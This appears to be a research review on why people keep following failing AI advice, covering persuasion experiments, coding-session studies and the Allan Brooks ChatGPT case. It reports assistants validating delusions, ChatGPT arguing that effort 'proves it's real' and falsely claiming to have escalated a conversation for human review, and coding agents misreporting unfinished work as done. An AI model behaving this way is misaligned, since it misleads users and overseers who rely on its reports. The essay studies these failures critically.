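Experiment 4 compared GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, with human advisors. The participants were 386 American adults, recruited online, with an average age of 37. Of these, 263 made decisions and the rest acted as advisors. Everyone who made decisions got feedback, and the experiment did not include an advisor that was always wrong.

Over all the conversations, the AI got agreement 83% of the time, compared with 65% for people. In first conversations where the two sides disagreed, before either had a track record, the AI persuaded 83%, compared with 50% for people. By the last conversation, an AI that had been right only half the time still did slightly better than people who had been right every time, 55% to 51%.

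This doesn't show that people would trust a chatbot over an expert they could pay, such as a mechanic, because the human advisors were other participants. They had to defend whichever answer they were given, which about half the time wasn't the one they had chosen themselves. Even when they were arguing for the right answer, they made false statements, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall, in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5.

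Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. Most of the evidence fits, especially the near-90% agreement in Experiment 2, where advisors had no chance to show they were accurate. Experiment 3 fits less well, because people seem to have become more willing to follow an advisor after seeing its good record confirmed. In an exploratory comparison in Experiment 4, agreement with the AI also rose from 74% to 90% when it had a perfect record. It is probably safer to say that trust starts high and can fall a long way.

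### How far the results carry

The first three experiments used psychology undergraduates at one American university, and no participant in any of the four experiments earned money for correct answers. People might check more carefully if a mistake would have practical consequences, such as a ruined gearbox. Five short chats in one sitting are also a poor substitute for months of using the same assistant. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5, and newer models may persuade differently.

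The instruction to argue for false answers matters more. Ordinary assistants mostly make unintentional mistakes, and they can change their answers. GPT-4.5 sometimes changed its answer despite its instructions, usually when it had been told to defend a false one. When an AI advisor gave up its position in a disagreement, students agreed with the answer it had been defending 8% of the time, compared with 71% when it held firm. Some of that gap must come from stubborn or well-informed students who made the advisor back down. Still, it suggests that an assistant's admission of error could be a useful signal to the user, and these experiments mostly removed that signal.

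Students who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were not. Students were more likely to end up agreeing with the advisor if its first message flattered them, but the researchers didn't vary flattery at random, so it may not have caused the agreement.

Finally, participants had to complete all five conversations, even if they decided the advisor was useless. The experiments therefore measured how much weight people give to advice already in front of them, but not whether they would abandon the advisor. In real life, some of those who rated it 2.5 out of 7 would presumably have stopped using it.

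### Choosing to ask

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let participants choose whether to consult an AI as they worked through seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. A chat window next to each problem connected them to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions, assigned at random, made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation in both cases.

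In Study 1, with 359 people, those who had the chat window opened it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed right answers 93% of the time and wrong answers 80% of the time. In Study 2, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per problem. In Study 3, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and were told after each problem whether they had got it right.

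| Study and condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 80% |
| 2, no time limit | 80% | 75% |
| 2, 30 seconds per problem | 67% | 72% |
| 3, no payment or feedback | 88% | 80% |
| 3, payment and feedback | 92% | 58% |

Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 80% figure overstates how much harm the AI did, because the wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach anyway. In Study 1, people without the AI got only 46% of the problems right. People with it got 71% right when it was accurate and 32% when it wasn't, so a faulty assistant lowered their accuracy by about 14 points.

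The experiments also did not observe the surrender itself, so a participant who thought hard, fell into the trap and then found that the AI agreed would count as having surrendered. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, found a similar gap when they reviewed studies of people using fallible AI systems. They distinguished between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it. Nearly all the studies measured whether people acted on the answer, but few measured doubt or checking directly.

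Study 3 is the most useful for a stalled user. With payment and feedback, people rejected wrong answers 42% of the time instead of 20%, and followed right answers slightly more often. They seem to have been checking the answers better, since general suspicion of the AI would have made them reject more right answers too.

The payment and the feedback always came together, so we can't tell which one helped. Greater effort may explain much of the improvement. Each participant also faced one problem without the AI, which 64% of the paid group with feedback got right, compared with 42% of the others. Learning that the assistant was unreliable can't explain that difference, because the assistant wasn't available for that problem.

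The AI's effect on confidence makes it harder for people to judge for themselves when to stop following its advice. In Study 1, people with the AI were 77% confident in their answers overall, compared with 65% for people without it, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong. Receiving more wrong answers didn't significantly reduce their confidence.

In these studies, the assistant's accuracy changed at random from one problem to the next, so following it was often a good idea. No participant faced an assistant that kept failing. The studies therefore show that people readily accept wrong answers, but not how they react to several in a row.

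### Don't people give up on machines that make mistakes?

A well-known finding seems to point the other way. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported five studies in which people could base a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, either their own or another person's. People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. The researchers attributed this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

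How participants saw the model perform is important. In the first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers predicting how well business students had done. Some of them first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the student's true result after each one, which made its errors obvious. The comparison group skipped this stage, so nobody watched the model make errors without learning that they were errors.

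Jones and colleagues' Experiment 2 included that missing case. Participants relied less on the failing advisor when they got feedback, as Dietvorst and colleagues would expect, but not when they got none. Experiment 4 found something like the predicted difference between machines and people. Between the first and last conversations, agreement with an AI that was right half the time fell from 74% to 55%, while agreement with equally accurate humans fell from 50% to 45%. However, agreement with the AI was also much higher to begin with.

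*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) also provides evidence of high initial trust. In its six experiments, ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The findings are consistent with each other if people trust algorithms at first, then trust them much less after seeing them make errors.

Visible feedback doesn't fully explain the difference from Dietvorst's results. After four confirmed failures, 61% of the students in Experiment 1 still followed the advisor, which hardly looks like aversion. Explanations could also matter, since GPT-4.5 gave reasons for all its advice, whereas a statistical model gives only a number. So could the terms of the choice, because Dietvorst's participants had money at stake and had to choose one forecaster for ten predictions at once, while the students could accept or reject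 each piece of advice. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time, so their role in the different results is plausible but unproven.

In the algorithm aversion studies, the model was more accurate than the humans, so people who dropped it after seeing it err were making a mistake. Users can learn from feedback that an assistant has failed, but they also have to ask whether the alternative would do better. Someone who abandons a mostly reliable assistant after one bad suggestion and guesses instead has stopped too early.

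### How much one failure should change

People may seem not to react to feedback on an AI's answers, even when they get it every time. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 answers, they learned whether the AI had been right and then rated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of cases, the rating didn't change.

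The researchers don't attribute unchanged ratings to stubbornness, since people may round to the nearest ten, get tired of the slider, or change their minds by too little to bother reporting. Ratings were more likely to change when the result was further from what the person had expected. When they did change, the size of the change was close to what a standard model of learning would predict, but this comparison is less informative because it includes only the ratings that changed.

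The learning model is useful here because it shows how long a reasonable person might keep trusting a failing assistant. It treats the user's starting belief as though it came from a number of earlier answers:

expected chance of being right = (S × p + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

Suppose a user starts out believing that an assistant is right 80% of the time (*p* = 0.8) and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers (*S* = 10). One failure lowers the estimate to 73%, and four in a row lower it to 57%. It takes seven in a row before the user thinks the next answer is more likely to be wrong than right. If the belief were only as firm as one based on two answers (*S* = 2), two failures would be enough.

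So a user who sees every failure and reasons well can still follow several bad suggestions, if earlier successes have earned the assistant a lot of trust. The mistake would be to bring trust earned on recipes and spreadsheets to a fault in a car's wiring. (The formula also treats all answers as equally informative, and a user who knows that car wiring is different should give the old successes less weight.)

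Without feedback, the successes and failures never enter the formula, so the estimate stays at 80% whether there have been seven wrong answers or seventy. This is roughly what happened in Experiment 2.

Everyday feedback falls between these cases. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice can take a long time to appear, and that a failed job application has many possible causes. Someone whose car still won't start finds out much sooner, but may blame a bad part or a loose connector instead of the assistant. A general reminder is a weak substitute for clear feedback. The students had read that the advisor might not always be correct and that they should think critically, and Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings about AI errors have weak and mixed effects.

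### Ignorance or sunk cost?

The students who followed a never-right advisor 89% of the time hadn't chosen it or paid for it, and each question was new, so they had almost no sunk cost and no earlier choice to justify. Not knowing about its failures was enough to keep them following it.

A long record of accepting bad advice is therefore not, by itself, evidence of escalation. The first thing to find out is whether the user knew the advice had failed. Sunk costs may still matter for people who have bought $500 of parts.

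An experiment could separate the two causes by varying both at once. Participants would look after a simulated boiler with 20 faults. For each fault, they could follow an assistant's advice for free or pay $1 for a technician who always succeeds, and each working repair would earn them $2. Following the assistant would earn more on average than hiring the technician only if the advice were right more than half the time, but it would always be wrong.

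Half the participants would see after each repair whether it had worked, and the rest would find out only at the end. Separately, a coin toss would decide who had to pay a nonrefundable $5 for access to the assistant. Those who got it free would start with $5 less, so everyone would have the same amount left to spend. Participants would all know about the coin toss, so nobody could take the fee as a sign of the assistant's quality. Before each fault, they would also estimate the chance that the assistant's next suggestion would work.

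If people stay with the assistant only because they don't know it is failing, then only those who can't see the results will stay, whether or not they paid. If sunk costs matter, the people who paid will stay longer even after watching it fail. The clearest sign would be a participant who gives the assistant a 30% chance of success, can afford the technician, and follows the assistant anyway. If paying instead made people rate the assistant more highly, the fee would be influencing them by changing their beliefs about it.

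Such a study would need about 320 people, with about 80 in each of the four groups, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the fee's effect among those who saw the results, if that effect were the 0.44 standard deviations that the earlier meta-analysis found for unfinished projects. Jones and colleagues' Experiment 3 had more participants than that.

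## Recorded work sessions in which the assistant keeps failing

Recordings of work sessions are the most direct evidence of when people leave a failing assistant, because people at work can stop using it whenever they like, whereas participants in the experiments with wrong advice couldn't quit. But nobody assigned the failures in these sessions at random, which makes it much harder to say why someone stayed or left.

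### Copying a website with ChatGPT

In *Should I Give Up Now?*, Tie, Yao and colleagues (2024) watched 26 people use ChatGPT to reproduce a tutorial website. The task had 13 parts worth three points each, from inserting a profile picture to building a form that saved what visitors typed. Twenty-one were students, mostly new to web development, who used GPT-4. The other five were professional developers, who used the slightly newer GPT-4o.

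Participants could take as long as they liked, search the web and edit the code by hand. The researchers recorded their screens, asked them to think aloud and interviewed them afterwards. They gave no lessons in writing prompts, because they wanted to see ordinary use.

ChatGPT most often failed by leaving things out, especially when someone gave it a whole file or screenshot at once. It also skipped set-up steps, lost track of earlier answers and rewrote all the code when someone wanted a small change. People split the job into smaller pieces, reworded their prompts or debugged the code themselves. In the end, 17 of the 26 people abandoned ChatGPT and seven more settled for results they weren't satisfied with.

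Some people stopped using the assistant early. About 26 minutes into one session, a developer looked at ChatGPT's second answer, said "This is not a good fix" and never sent another prompt. Two minutes later the developer was editing the code by hand. A student stopped after the fifth exchange, worried that describing the next part to ChatGPT would lead "down a rabbit hole," and spent about 19 minutes building it without help. Both kept working toward their goal without the assistant, whereas a theory of escalation would predict that they would keep using it.

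The figure of 17 may overstate how many participants actually gave up on ChatGPT. After the session, the researchers asked each participant whether there had been points where they wanted to give up on it. They counted a yes as abandonment after checking the recording to rule out passing frustration. Elsewhere the paper describes the same 17 as people who had moments when they wanted to stop. The count might therefore include people who wanted to quit but carried on, who are the best candidates for escalation.

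### What went with giving up

Tie and colleagues then looked for what predicted abandonment. Compared with helpful answers, unhelpful ones went with about 11 times the odds of abandoning ChatGPT, and partly helpful ones with about three times the odds. (Odds aren't probabilities. If 20% of people would leave after helpful answers, 11 times the odds means that about 73% would leave after unhelpful ones.)

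It is easy to believe that unhelpful answers drive people away, but how strongly they do so is less certain. The researchers judged helpfulness largely by what participants did with the code, counting an answer as helpful if they kept it and unhelpful if they deleted it all or started again. Participants who were already fed up were probably quicker to delete code, so this measure may itself create part of the link between unhelpful answers and abandonment. The analysis also has 302 rows, one for each part of the job that a participant tackled, but only 26 separate outcomes, because each person has a single abandonment label. The researchers report that the model included a separate term for each participant, which is hard to reconcile with a label that never varies within a participant.

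Completion scores didn't predict abandonment. The scores cover the finished website, including whatever people built by hand after they left the assistant, so they can't show whether leaving did harm or whether anyone left at the right time.

Each additional prompt was associated with 17% lower odds of abandonment. This fits a theory of escalation, in which people find it harder to leave the more they have put in, but it could also arise because people who leave early send fewer prompts. Suppose 100 people start a job that takes five prompts, and after each of the first four, one in five of those remaining gives up. About 41 people send all five prompts and finish, so higher prompt counts go with less abandonment even though the chance of quitting was the same after each of the first four prompts.

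| Prompts sent | People | Of whom gave up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 41 | 0 |

Everyone who sent fewer than five prompts gave up, and no one who sent five did. People who sent more prompts were therefore much less likely to have given up, but the chance of quitting was the same after the fourth prompt as after the first. The association therefore doesn't show that people became less likely to quit as they continued. The very small hazard ratio in the earlier study of undergraduates has the same weakness.

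Tracking the chance of quitting after each successive failure would be better but still inconclusive. Impatient people leave first, so those who remain after ten failures were probably more patient to begin with.

The results on experience are mixed. More years of coding went with lower odds of abandonment. But each extra prompt lowered those odds more for students than for professionals, and the paper's discussion describes the professionals as switching to alternatives sooner. Three of the five professionals consulted outside sources, compared with two of the 21 students. Experienced people could be less likely to get fed up at first but quicker to leave as the prompts add up, which would fit both findings. Five professionals are too few to tell, and they used a different model from the students.

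### Whose fault was it?

P29, a professional developer, gave up after four failed attempts and found a useful tutorial online. P29 described trying again as "wasting time on something that doesn't work." P14, a student, failed ten times, blamed themselves and didn't look for help elsewhere.

P14 was partly right to blame the prompts. One of them, "How do I create a webpage in HTML?", was far too broad for this task. But self-blame can keep a person trying indefinitely, even without sunk costs, because there is always another wording that might work. This is close to the mistake of the dishwasher owner who resets the odds to 60% after every failure.

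It also complicates the idea that users will readily blame the assistant for bad suggestions. P29 had the same doubt at one point, after several reworded prompts changed nothing: "I don't know if it's a problem with my prompts or with ChatGPT." The difference may be that somebody with more than five years' experience knew where else to look. Two people are too few to confirm this, but the comparison suggests that a stalled user may need the name of a good alternative more than a warning.

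### The same task with a newer model

The researchers later repeated the study with six more professional developers and GPT-5.1. This model could produce a near-complete copy of the page from a screenshot, so the early struggles mostly disappeared. But when people then asked for small changes, they got partial rewrites, or the same code described as different. "The more I try to fix this, the worse it gets," one developer said. The most common failure was now an answer that didn't reflect changes to the prompt.

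A strong start could make it harder to recognize when progress has stalled. If one prompt gets someone's page nearly right, they have good reason to expect that another will finish it. This fits the earlier worry about work that seems almost done, although six sessions aren't enough to test it.

GPT-5.1 also tended to end its answers by suggesting what to do next. These suggestions led one developer, P31, to spend more than 20 minutes trying to add animations that the task didn't require. P31 stalled, but sunk costs may not have been the reason, at least at first, because each suggestion took only a few seconds to accept and seemed likely to bring progress. P31 eventually switched to an online tutorial, partly because it was "more fun."

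OpenAI has since released much stronger models, which probably fail less often on a page like this. But even if a model can build the animations, its suggestions can still lead people to build ones they don't need. Tie and colleagues recommend that ChatGPT detect unproductive runs of prompts and offer guidance, but they didn't test such a feature.

### Longer conversations fail more often

Researchers had set the website task, but *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) collected conversations that students had started for their own reasons. For two weeks, students at one American university used a browser extension to submit ChatGPT conversations, describe what they had wanted and how it had gone, and rate their satisfaction. The analysis covers 194 conversations from 25 students. A conversation counted as a failure only if the student's comments or rating showed that it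 hadn't met the goal.

Conversations with at least one follow-up prompt failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those with a single prompt. Failed conversations averaged 6.11 user turns, and successful ones averaged 3.12. The medians were lower, at 4 and 2, because a few conversations ran very long, but the gap remained when the researchers capped the turn counts.

These figures don't show that follow-up prompts cause failure. Failure leads to follow-ups, because people who get a good answer straight away have little reason to ask again. Difficult tasks probably lead to both. Coding conversations, for example, had the most follow-ups and a failure rate of 32%. Since 70% of the conversations with follow-ups didn't fail, a warning based on turn counts could often be wrong.

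The students also chose which conversations to submit, and the researchers had asked for ones worth reflecting on, good or bad. The rates therefore describe memorable conversations rather than typical ones. Students may not have thought to submit a quick question that got a useless answer. If many of those are missing, single-prompt conversations will look more reliable than they are.

The students' comments are more informative than the rates. One decided, without prompting from the assistant, to give up on a coding problem because it had become "too much work to continue troubleshooting." Another complained that ChatGPT had "talked in circles," worked on the problem alone for a while and then came back with more questions. This might look like one long stall in a log, but the student had changed method halfway through. A third, whose transcript showed no sign of a problem, sent 16 follow-ups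 and rated the conversation four out of five, but noted that about 10% of what ChatGPT said was inaccurate.

### Does a bad start predict a bad end?

Knowing how often conversations recover would help a user decide whether to try again. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 378 coding conversations from two large public collections, most of them with models several generations older than current ones. An AI model scored the user's likely satisfaction with each answer from 1 to 5, and human reviewers who checked a sample of the scores agreed with more than 87% of them.

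Conversations rarely moved from low satisfaction to high. Bug fixing also became more common as they went on. It made up between 11.5% and 15.1% of the main tasks in conversations of two to four turns, but 25.5% at the fifth turn and 27.5% at the sixth. Some longer conversations returned to requests for information, which the researchers attributed to users rephrasing the question or looking for alternatives after poor answers.

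If recovery is that rare, an early failure should lower a user's hopes more than it did in the dishwasher example. But logs are likely to miss recoveries. A user whose code finally works may close the window without saying so, leaving a complaint as the last sign of how things went. Zhang and colleagues also used a model to split conversations by topic before analyzing them. If a user dropped a failing approach and succeeded with another, the failure and the success could end up in different conversations.

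The models' age matters here too. GPT-3.5 may have given a poor first answer because the task was beyond it, while a current model may more often do so because it misunderstood the request, which one more prompt could fix.

### When pushing back pays off

More recent records come from coding agents, which edit files and run commands themselves rather than just suggesting code. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analyzed 20,574 sessions recorded up to April 2026. They used an AI model to find episodes in which a developer's objection showed that the agent had gone wrong, and ended up with 16,118.

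Only 9.3% of the episodes ended in a visible resolution. Among those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91% of cases, caught its own mistake in 3%, and left the developer to take over in the rest. Developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success, so agents may recover more often than the 9.3% suggests. The 91% covers only episodes with a visible resolution, so it isn't a measure of how often objecting works overall. Still, the agents seldom visibly corrected themselves, so getting good work out of them takes some persistence.

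After a session with at least one such episode, the next session on the same project had a 52% chance of another, compared with 34% after a session without one. This may be because developers persisted with a failing approach, but difficult projects and demanding developers would produce the same pattern.

These episodes became less frequent per user message between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share involved agents misreporting their own work, usually by saying something was finished or fixed when it wasn't. Misreporting occurred in 23% of episodes over the whole period. False reports of success are particularly harmful to someone deciding when to stop, because they look like the feedback that person needs.

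Users often object even when the work is going well. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions and found that users corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent in about half of all turns. Yet an AI judge gave 87.5% of the sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100. A warning after every second or third objection would therefore interrupt many people whose work was going well.

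Baumann and colleagues point out that their scores cover only the sessions they captured. The average score was 73.2, but it would fall to 58.6 if uncaptured, abandoned sessions made up 20% of the total and scored zero. Nobody knows the real share of such sessions. Most of the studies here have the same limitation, because they cover only conversations that somebody recorded and shared.

People can also stop too soon. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) describes a data-science student who wanted labels on a pie chart. The generated code produced errors, and a button for explaining the error didn't help. The student settled for a chart without labels, saying it "seems like it either do the label or a pie." Pie charts can have labels, and other students got the charts they wanted by persisting through several different mistakes. Telling this student to stop would have confirmed a false belief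 about what was possible, but suggesting another method might have helped.

### Conversations that don't feel like failures

Most of these users could tell that something was wrong, but users often couldn't in the conversations studied in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The team, led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They were looking for "disempowerment," meaning that a user ends up believing something false, or judging or acting in ways that don't fit their own values.

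Serious cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. About one in 2,100 showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and about one in 5,600 showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. The last two figures are probably too low, because people don't always come back to report what they did.

When users' beliefs were at risk, Claude usually endorsed something they already suspected. A user might describe a few coincidences, get emphatic confirmation that someone was following them, and return with more coincidences. Most of these conversations escalated in this way. Some users who adopted the beliefs ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the beliefs when the conversation ended.

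The users didn't think they were on a failing course, so this isn't escalation of commitment as psychologists define it. They were more like the students who kept following wrong advice when nobody showed them the right answers. The study is therefore relevant to stalled progress only by analogy, as an example of what can happen when a conversation goes badly and the user has no way to notice.

The users who acted against their own values look different at first, but regret was bound to be common among them because the researchers used expressions of regret to identify these cases. Many had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and some regretted it "instantly." Some had just been blocked or rejected, but the way the cases were selected makes it hard to conclude that quick feedback from another person changed their minds.

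Users' ratings wouldn't have revealed the problem with false beliefs. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. An assistant that waited for signs of dissatisfaction before urging someone to stop would miss many of these users.

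Sharma and colleagues also found people who consulted Claude compulsively about medical, legal and family matters, sometimes across hundreds of exchanges. Some dismissed therapy or relatives as useless, and some avoided other help even though Claude had recommended it. This is direct evidence that a referral can fail, but it comes from an AI-written summary of a group of conversations, with no count of how often this happened. About a quarter of the conversations with marked reliance involved somebody whose other sources of support had collapsed, so Claude may have been referring them to help they didn't have.

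Because the study looked at each conversation separately, it can't show whether somebody saw a doctor the next day or came back to Claude for another month. It does suggest that unnoticed trouble is more likely in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in those about software. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and fewer than 1% of those about software. Most of the recorded stalls come from software, where a user can usually run the code and see that it doesn't work.

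## Individual cases of long reliance on bad guidance

Chat logs rarely show what someone did after closing the chat. Court filings and interviews sometimes do, but only for a few people, most of them with an extraordinary story. These cases can show that an assistant is able to keep someone on a failing course for weeks, but not how often that happens, because people who drop a bad idea the same evening are unlikely to be interviewed about it.

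The most fully documented case is that of Allan Brooks, a recruiter from Cobourg, Ontario, who spent most of May 2025 believing that he and ChatGPT had invented a new kind of mathematics. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). Brooks is suing OpenAI, so some details below are his lawyers' allegations.

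### Nineteen days in May

On May 6, Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and later asked ChatGPT about the number. Just 36 messages later, ChatGPT announced that he had "pierced the veil," according to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026). Brooks had suggested that numbers might change over time. ChatGPT treated this as a theory, named it chronoarithmics and began listing uses for it. When Brooks objected that he hadn't finished high school, ChatGPT brought up Leonardo da Vinci. Four friends who saw screenshots were enthusiastic too, which suggests that the replies could persuade people who had invested nothing in the project.

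By the evening of May 8, ChatGPT was telling Brooks that the theory was worth patenting, and he had bought a $275-a-year subscription to try the theory on cryptography. ChatGPT soon claimed that it and Brooks had broken the encryption that banks and governments rely on. ChatGPT prepared warnings, which Brooks sent on May 15 to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and cryptography experts. One expert replied with some puzzles to crack, then stopped writing. By May 24, Brooks was contacting astronomers about a supposed message from aliens.

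He had doubts almost from the start. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) counts more than 50 times that he asked ChatGPT for a reality check, and alleges that it reassured him every time. He also consulted Gemini, Google's assistant, twice.

| Date | What Brooks raised | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| May 6 | Whether he sounded crazy or delusional | ChatGPT: "Not even remotely crazy" |
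| May 13 | Whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-playing loop | ChatGPT: no, and he wasn't hallucinating |
| Mid-May | Whether the theory held up | Gemini: if it did, he would be a genius of a kind almost never seen |
| May 19 | His brother's view that he was manic | ChatGPT: his brother hadn't seen the whole process |
| May 24 | The odds that such a discovery was wrong | Gemini: its chance of being real was "approaching 0%" |

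Brooks had very little feedback that he could use to check whether the theory was true. He ran code, but he had no training in computer science and relied on ChatGPT to explain the results. The agencies' silence could have counted against the theory, but ChatGPT told him that people weren't answering because the discovery was so serious, and that at least one security agency was probably watching him. Silence is weak evidence in any case, since a busy agency might also ignore a genuine warning. Ambiguous feedback of this kind encouraged escalation in the laboratory.

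Apart from the subscription fee, he mostly gave up time and risked his reputation. According to the complaint, he used ChatGPT for over 300 hours in 21 days. That is more than 14 hours a day, which may be too high for a man with a job and children, although Milton also reports more than ten hours a day. He used up a week of vacation, and at ChatGPT's suggestion he described himself on LinkedIn as an independent researcher.

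On May 13, ChatGPT cited that effort as a reason to continue. According to the transcript in the complaint, it listed the debugging, the frustration and the late nights, and concluded that "that fight proves it's real." Effort doesn't prove that, but a user who accepts the argument will grow more confident with every hour of work, whether or not any of it succeeds. ChatGPT also gave the user a reason to honor a sunk cost, which people in the escalation experiments had to supply for themselves.

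### Two conversations with Gemini

The usual account is that a second AI model led Brooks to stop believing ChatGPT. The complaint and *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), which cites the New York Times, both give this account. But Milton adds that Gemini had encouraged Brooks in an earlier conversation.

On May 24, Brooks realized that his first prompts had been leading, so he opened a new chat, presented the discovery as a hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be wrong. By then he had also written to dozens of junior researchers about a message from aliens, and it bothered him that none had replied. He was already close to giving up on the theory when Gemini answered.

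He resisted at first, carrying messages between the two assistants for about half an hour until ChatGPT could no longer defend the discovery and admitted that it wasn't real. That is a short time to give up something that had taken over his life for 19 days. If he had mainly been protecting the effort he had put in, he would probably have held out longer. This looks more like overreliance than escalation, although ChatGPT's appeal to his effort may have helped keep him going until then.

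Gemini hadn't tested the mathematics, so its second opinion just happened to be right. The case doesn't show that switching to another assistant is a dependable remedy. 404 Media describes a later test with simulated users who showed signs of delusion, in which Gemini was among the worst performers and the newest GPT model and Claude were the safest. Asking a neutral question in an empty chat may have helped Brooks more than switching to another company's assistant, but he did both at once, so the case can't show which mattered more.

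### Adler's findings and proposals

About two months before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published classifiers, programs that label messages for particular traits. Adler later ran some of them on Brooks's transcripts. In one conversation, they flagged 83% of ChatGPT's more than 200 messages for over-validating Brooks, 86% for unwavering agreement and 91% for affirming that he was unique. Adler told Nolan that this signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop." Zeff (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, says it is unclear whether OpenAI was using such tools on live conversations at the time.

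The percentages are striking, but they don't establish that the tools would have picked Brooks out. They come from one conversation, and the rates varied between conversations. The classifiers also measure agreement and flattery, not whether a claim is false. An agreeable model might set them off while helping somebody plan a birthday party, so the useful comparison is with the rate in ordinary chats. (OpenAI had withdrawn an especially flattering update about a week before Brooks began.)

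After Brooks stopped believing this, he told ChatGPT to report what had happened. It answered that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now," and later that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident." Both claims were false. Adler found them convincing enough to check, despite having worked at OpenAI for four years, and the company confirmed that ChatGPT had no way to trigger such a review.

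A false promise like this gives users a reason to stay in the chat, because they think a human is on the way. Brooks's lawyers cite ChatGPT's long, contrite confession as a sign that OpenAI knew what he was going through. But at about the same time, ChatGPT was falsely claiming to have sent reports to OpenAI, so its account of its own behavior is weak evidence. The confession did help Brooks to stop, which fits the earlier finding that students rarely followed an advisor that had backed down.

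Brooks emailed OpenAI's support team himself rather than rely on ChatGPT's promise. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. In a later reply, which the complaint quotes, the support team conceded "a critical failure in the safeguards."

Adler wants companies to give each assistant an accurate list of its own features and test whether it describes them honestly. He also wants support teams that can deal with users in crisis. Zeff lists further proposals from the same analysis: running the classifiers on current conversations, searching for at-risk users by concept instead of keyword, and nudging people to start new chats more often. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards work less well in long conversations.

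These ideas are sensible, but the case doesn't test them. Starting a new chat might have helped Brooks less than expected. A month earlier, OpenAI had given ChatGPT the ability to draw on a user's previous chats, so a new one might have begun with chronoarithmics already in memory. A suggestion to start one would probably need to include an offer to exclude earlier chats. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version, and that ChatGPT now encourages breaks in long sessions and directs distressed people to professional help.

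### Three months of the wrong salt

A 60-year-old man asked ChatGPT about cutting out table salt, then replaced it with sodium bromide he bought online. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that he kept this up for three months before arriving at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. His bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range, and he spent three weeks in the hospital.

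*After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide* reports that the doctors who published the case never saw the man's ChatGPT logs. So nobody knows whether ChatGPT encouraged him to continue or only answered one question, perhaps a badly worded one. Following the advice required little of him beyond buying the chemical and sticking to a diet. A single answer may have been enough to keep him going, because nothing obvious happened to contradict it.

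He eventually developed symptoms, but their cause was hard to recognize. 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* reports that he believed his neighbor was poisoning him. He was being poisoned, but by the salt. Hospital staff had to make that connection, and he described how the diet had begun only after doctors had his psychosis under control.

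### A lawsuit that was already over

Graciela Dela Torre's case differs because she reportedly got clear feedback early and continued anyway. In January 2024, she settled a claim for disability benefits against an American subsidiary of the Japanese insurer Nippon Life, and the court dismissed her case permanently. The following account comes from Nippon Life's (2026) complaint against OpenAI. Dela Torre isn't a party to that suit, and the complaint gives only her opponent's side.

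A year after settling, she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her it was impossible. The complaint alleges, without quoting the exchange, that she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and that ChatGPT concluded he was. She fired her lawyers and filed a motion to reopen, which Nippon says ChatGPT drafted. The judge denied it about three weeks later, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit."

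In March 2025, she added Nippon to a second lawsuit, against two other companies. The insurer alleges that she filed more than 50 motions and requests in that case over the following year, all written with ChatGPT's help. One cited a court decision that doesn't exist. She still hadn't stopped when Nippon sued OpenAI in March 2026.

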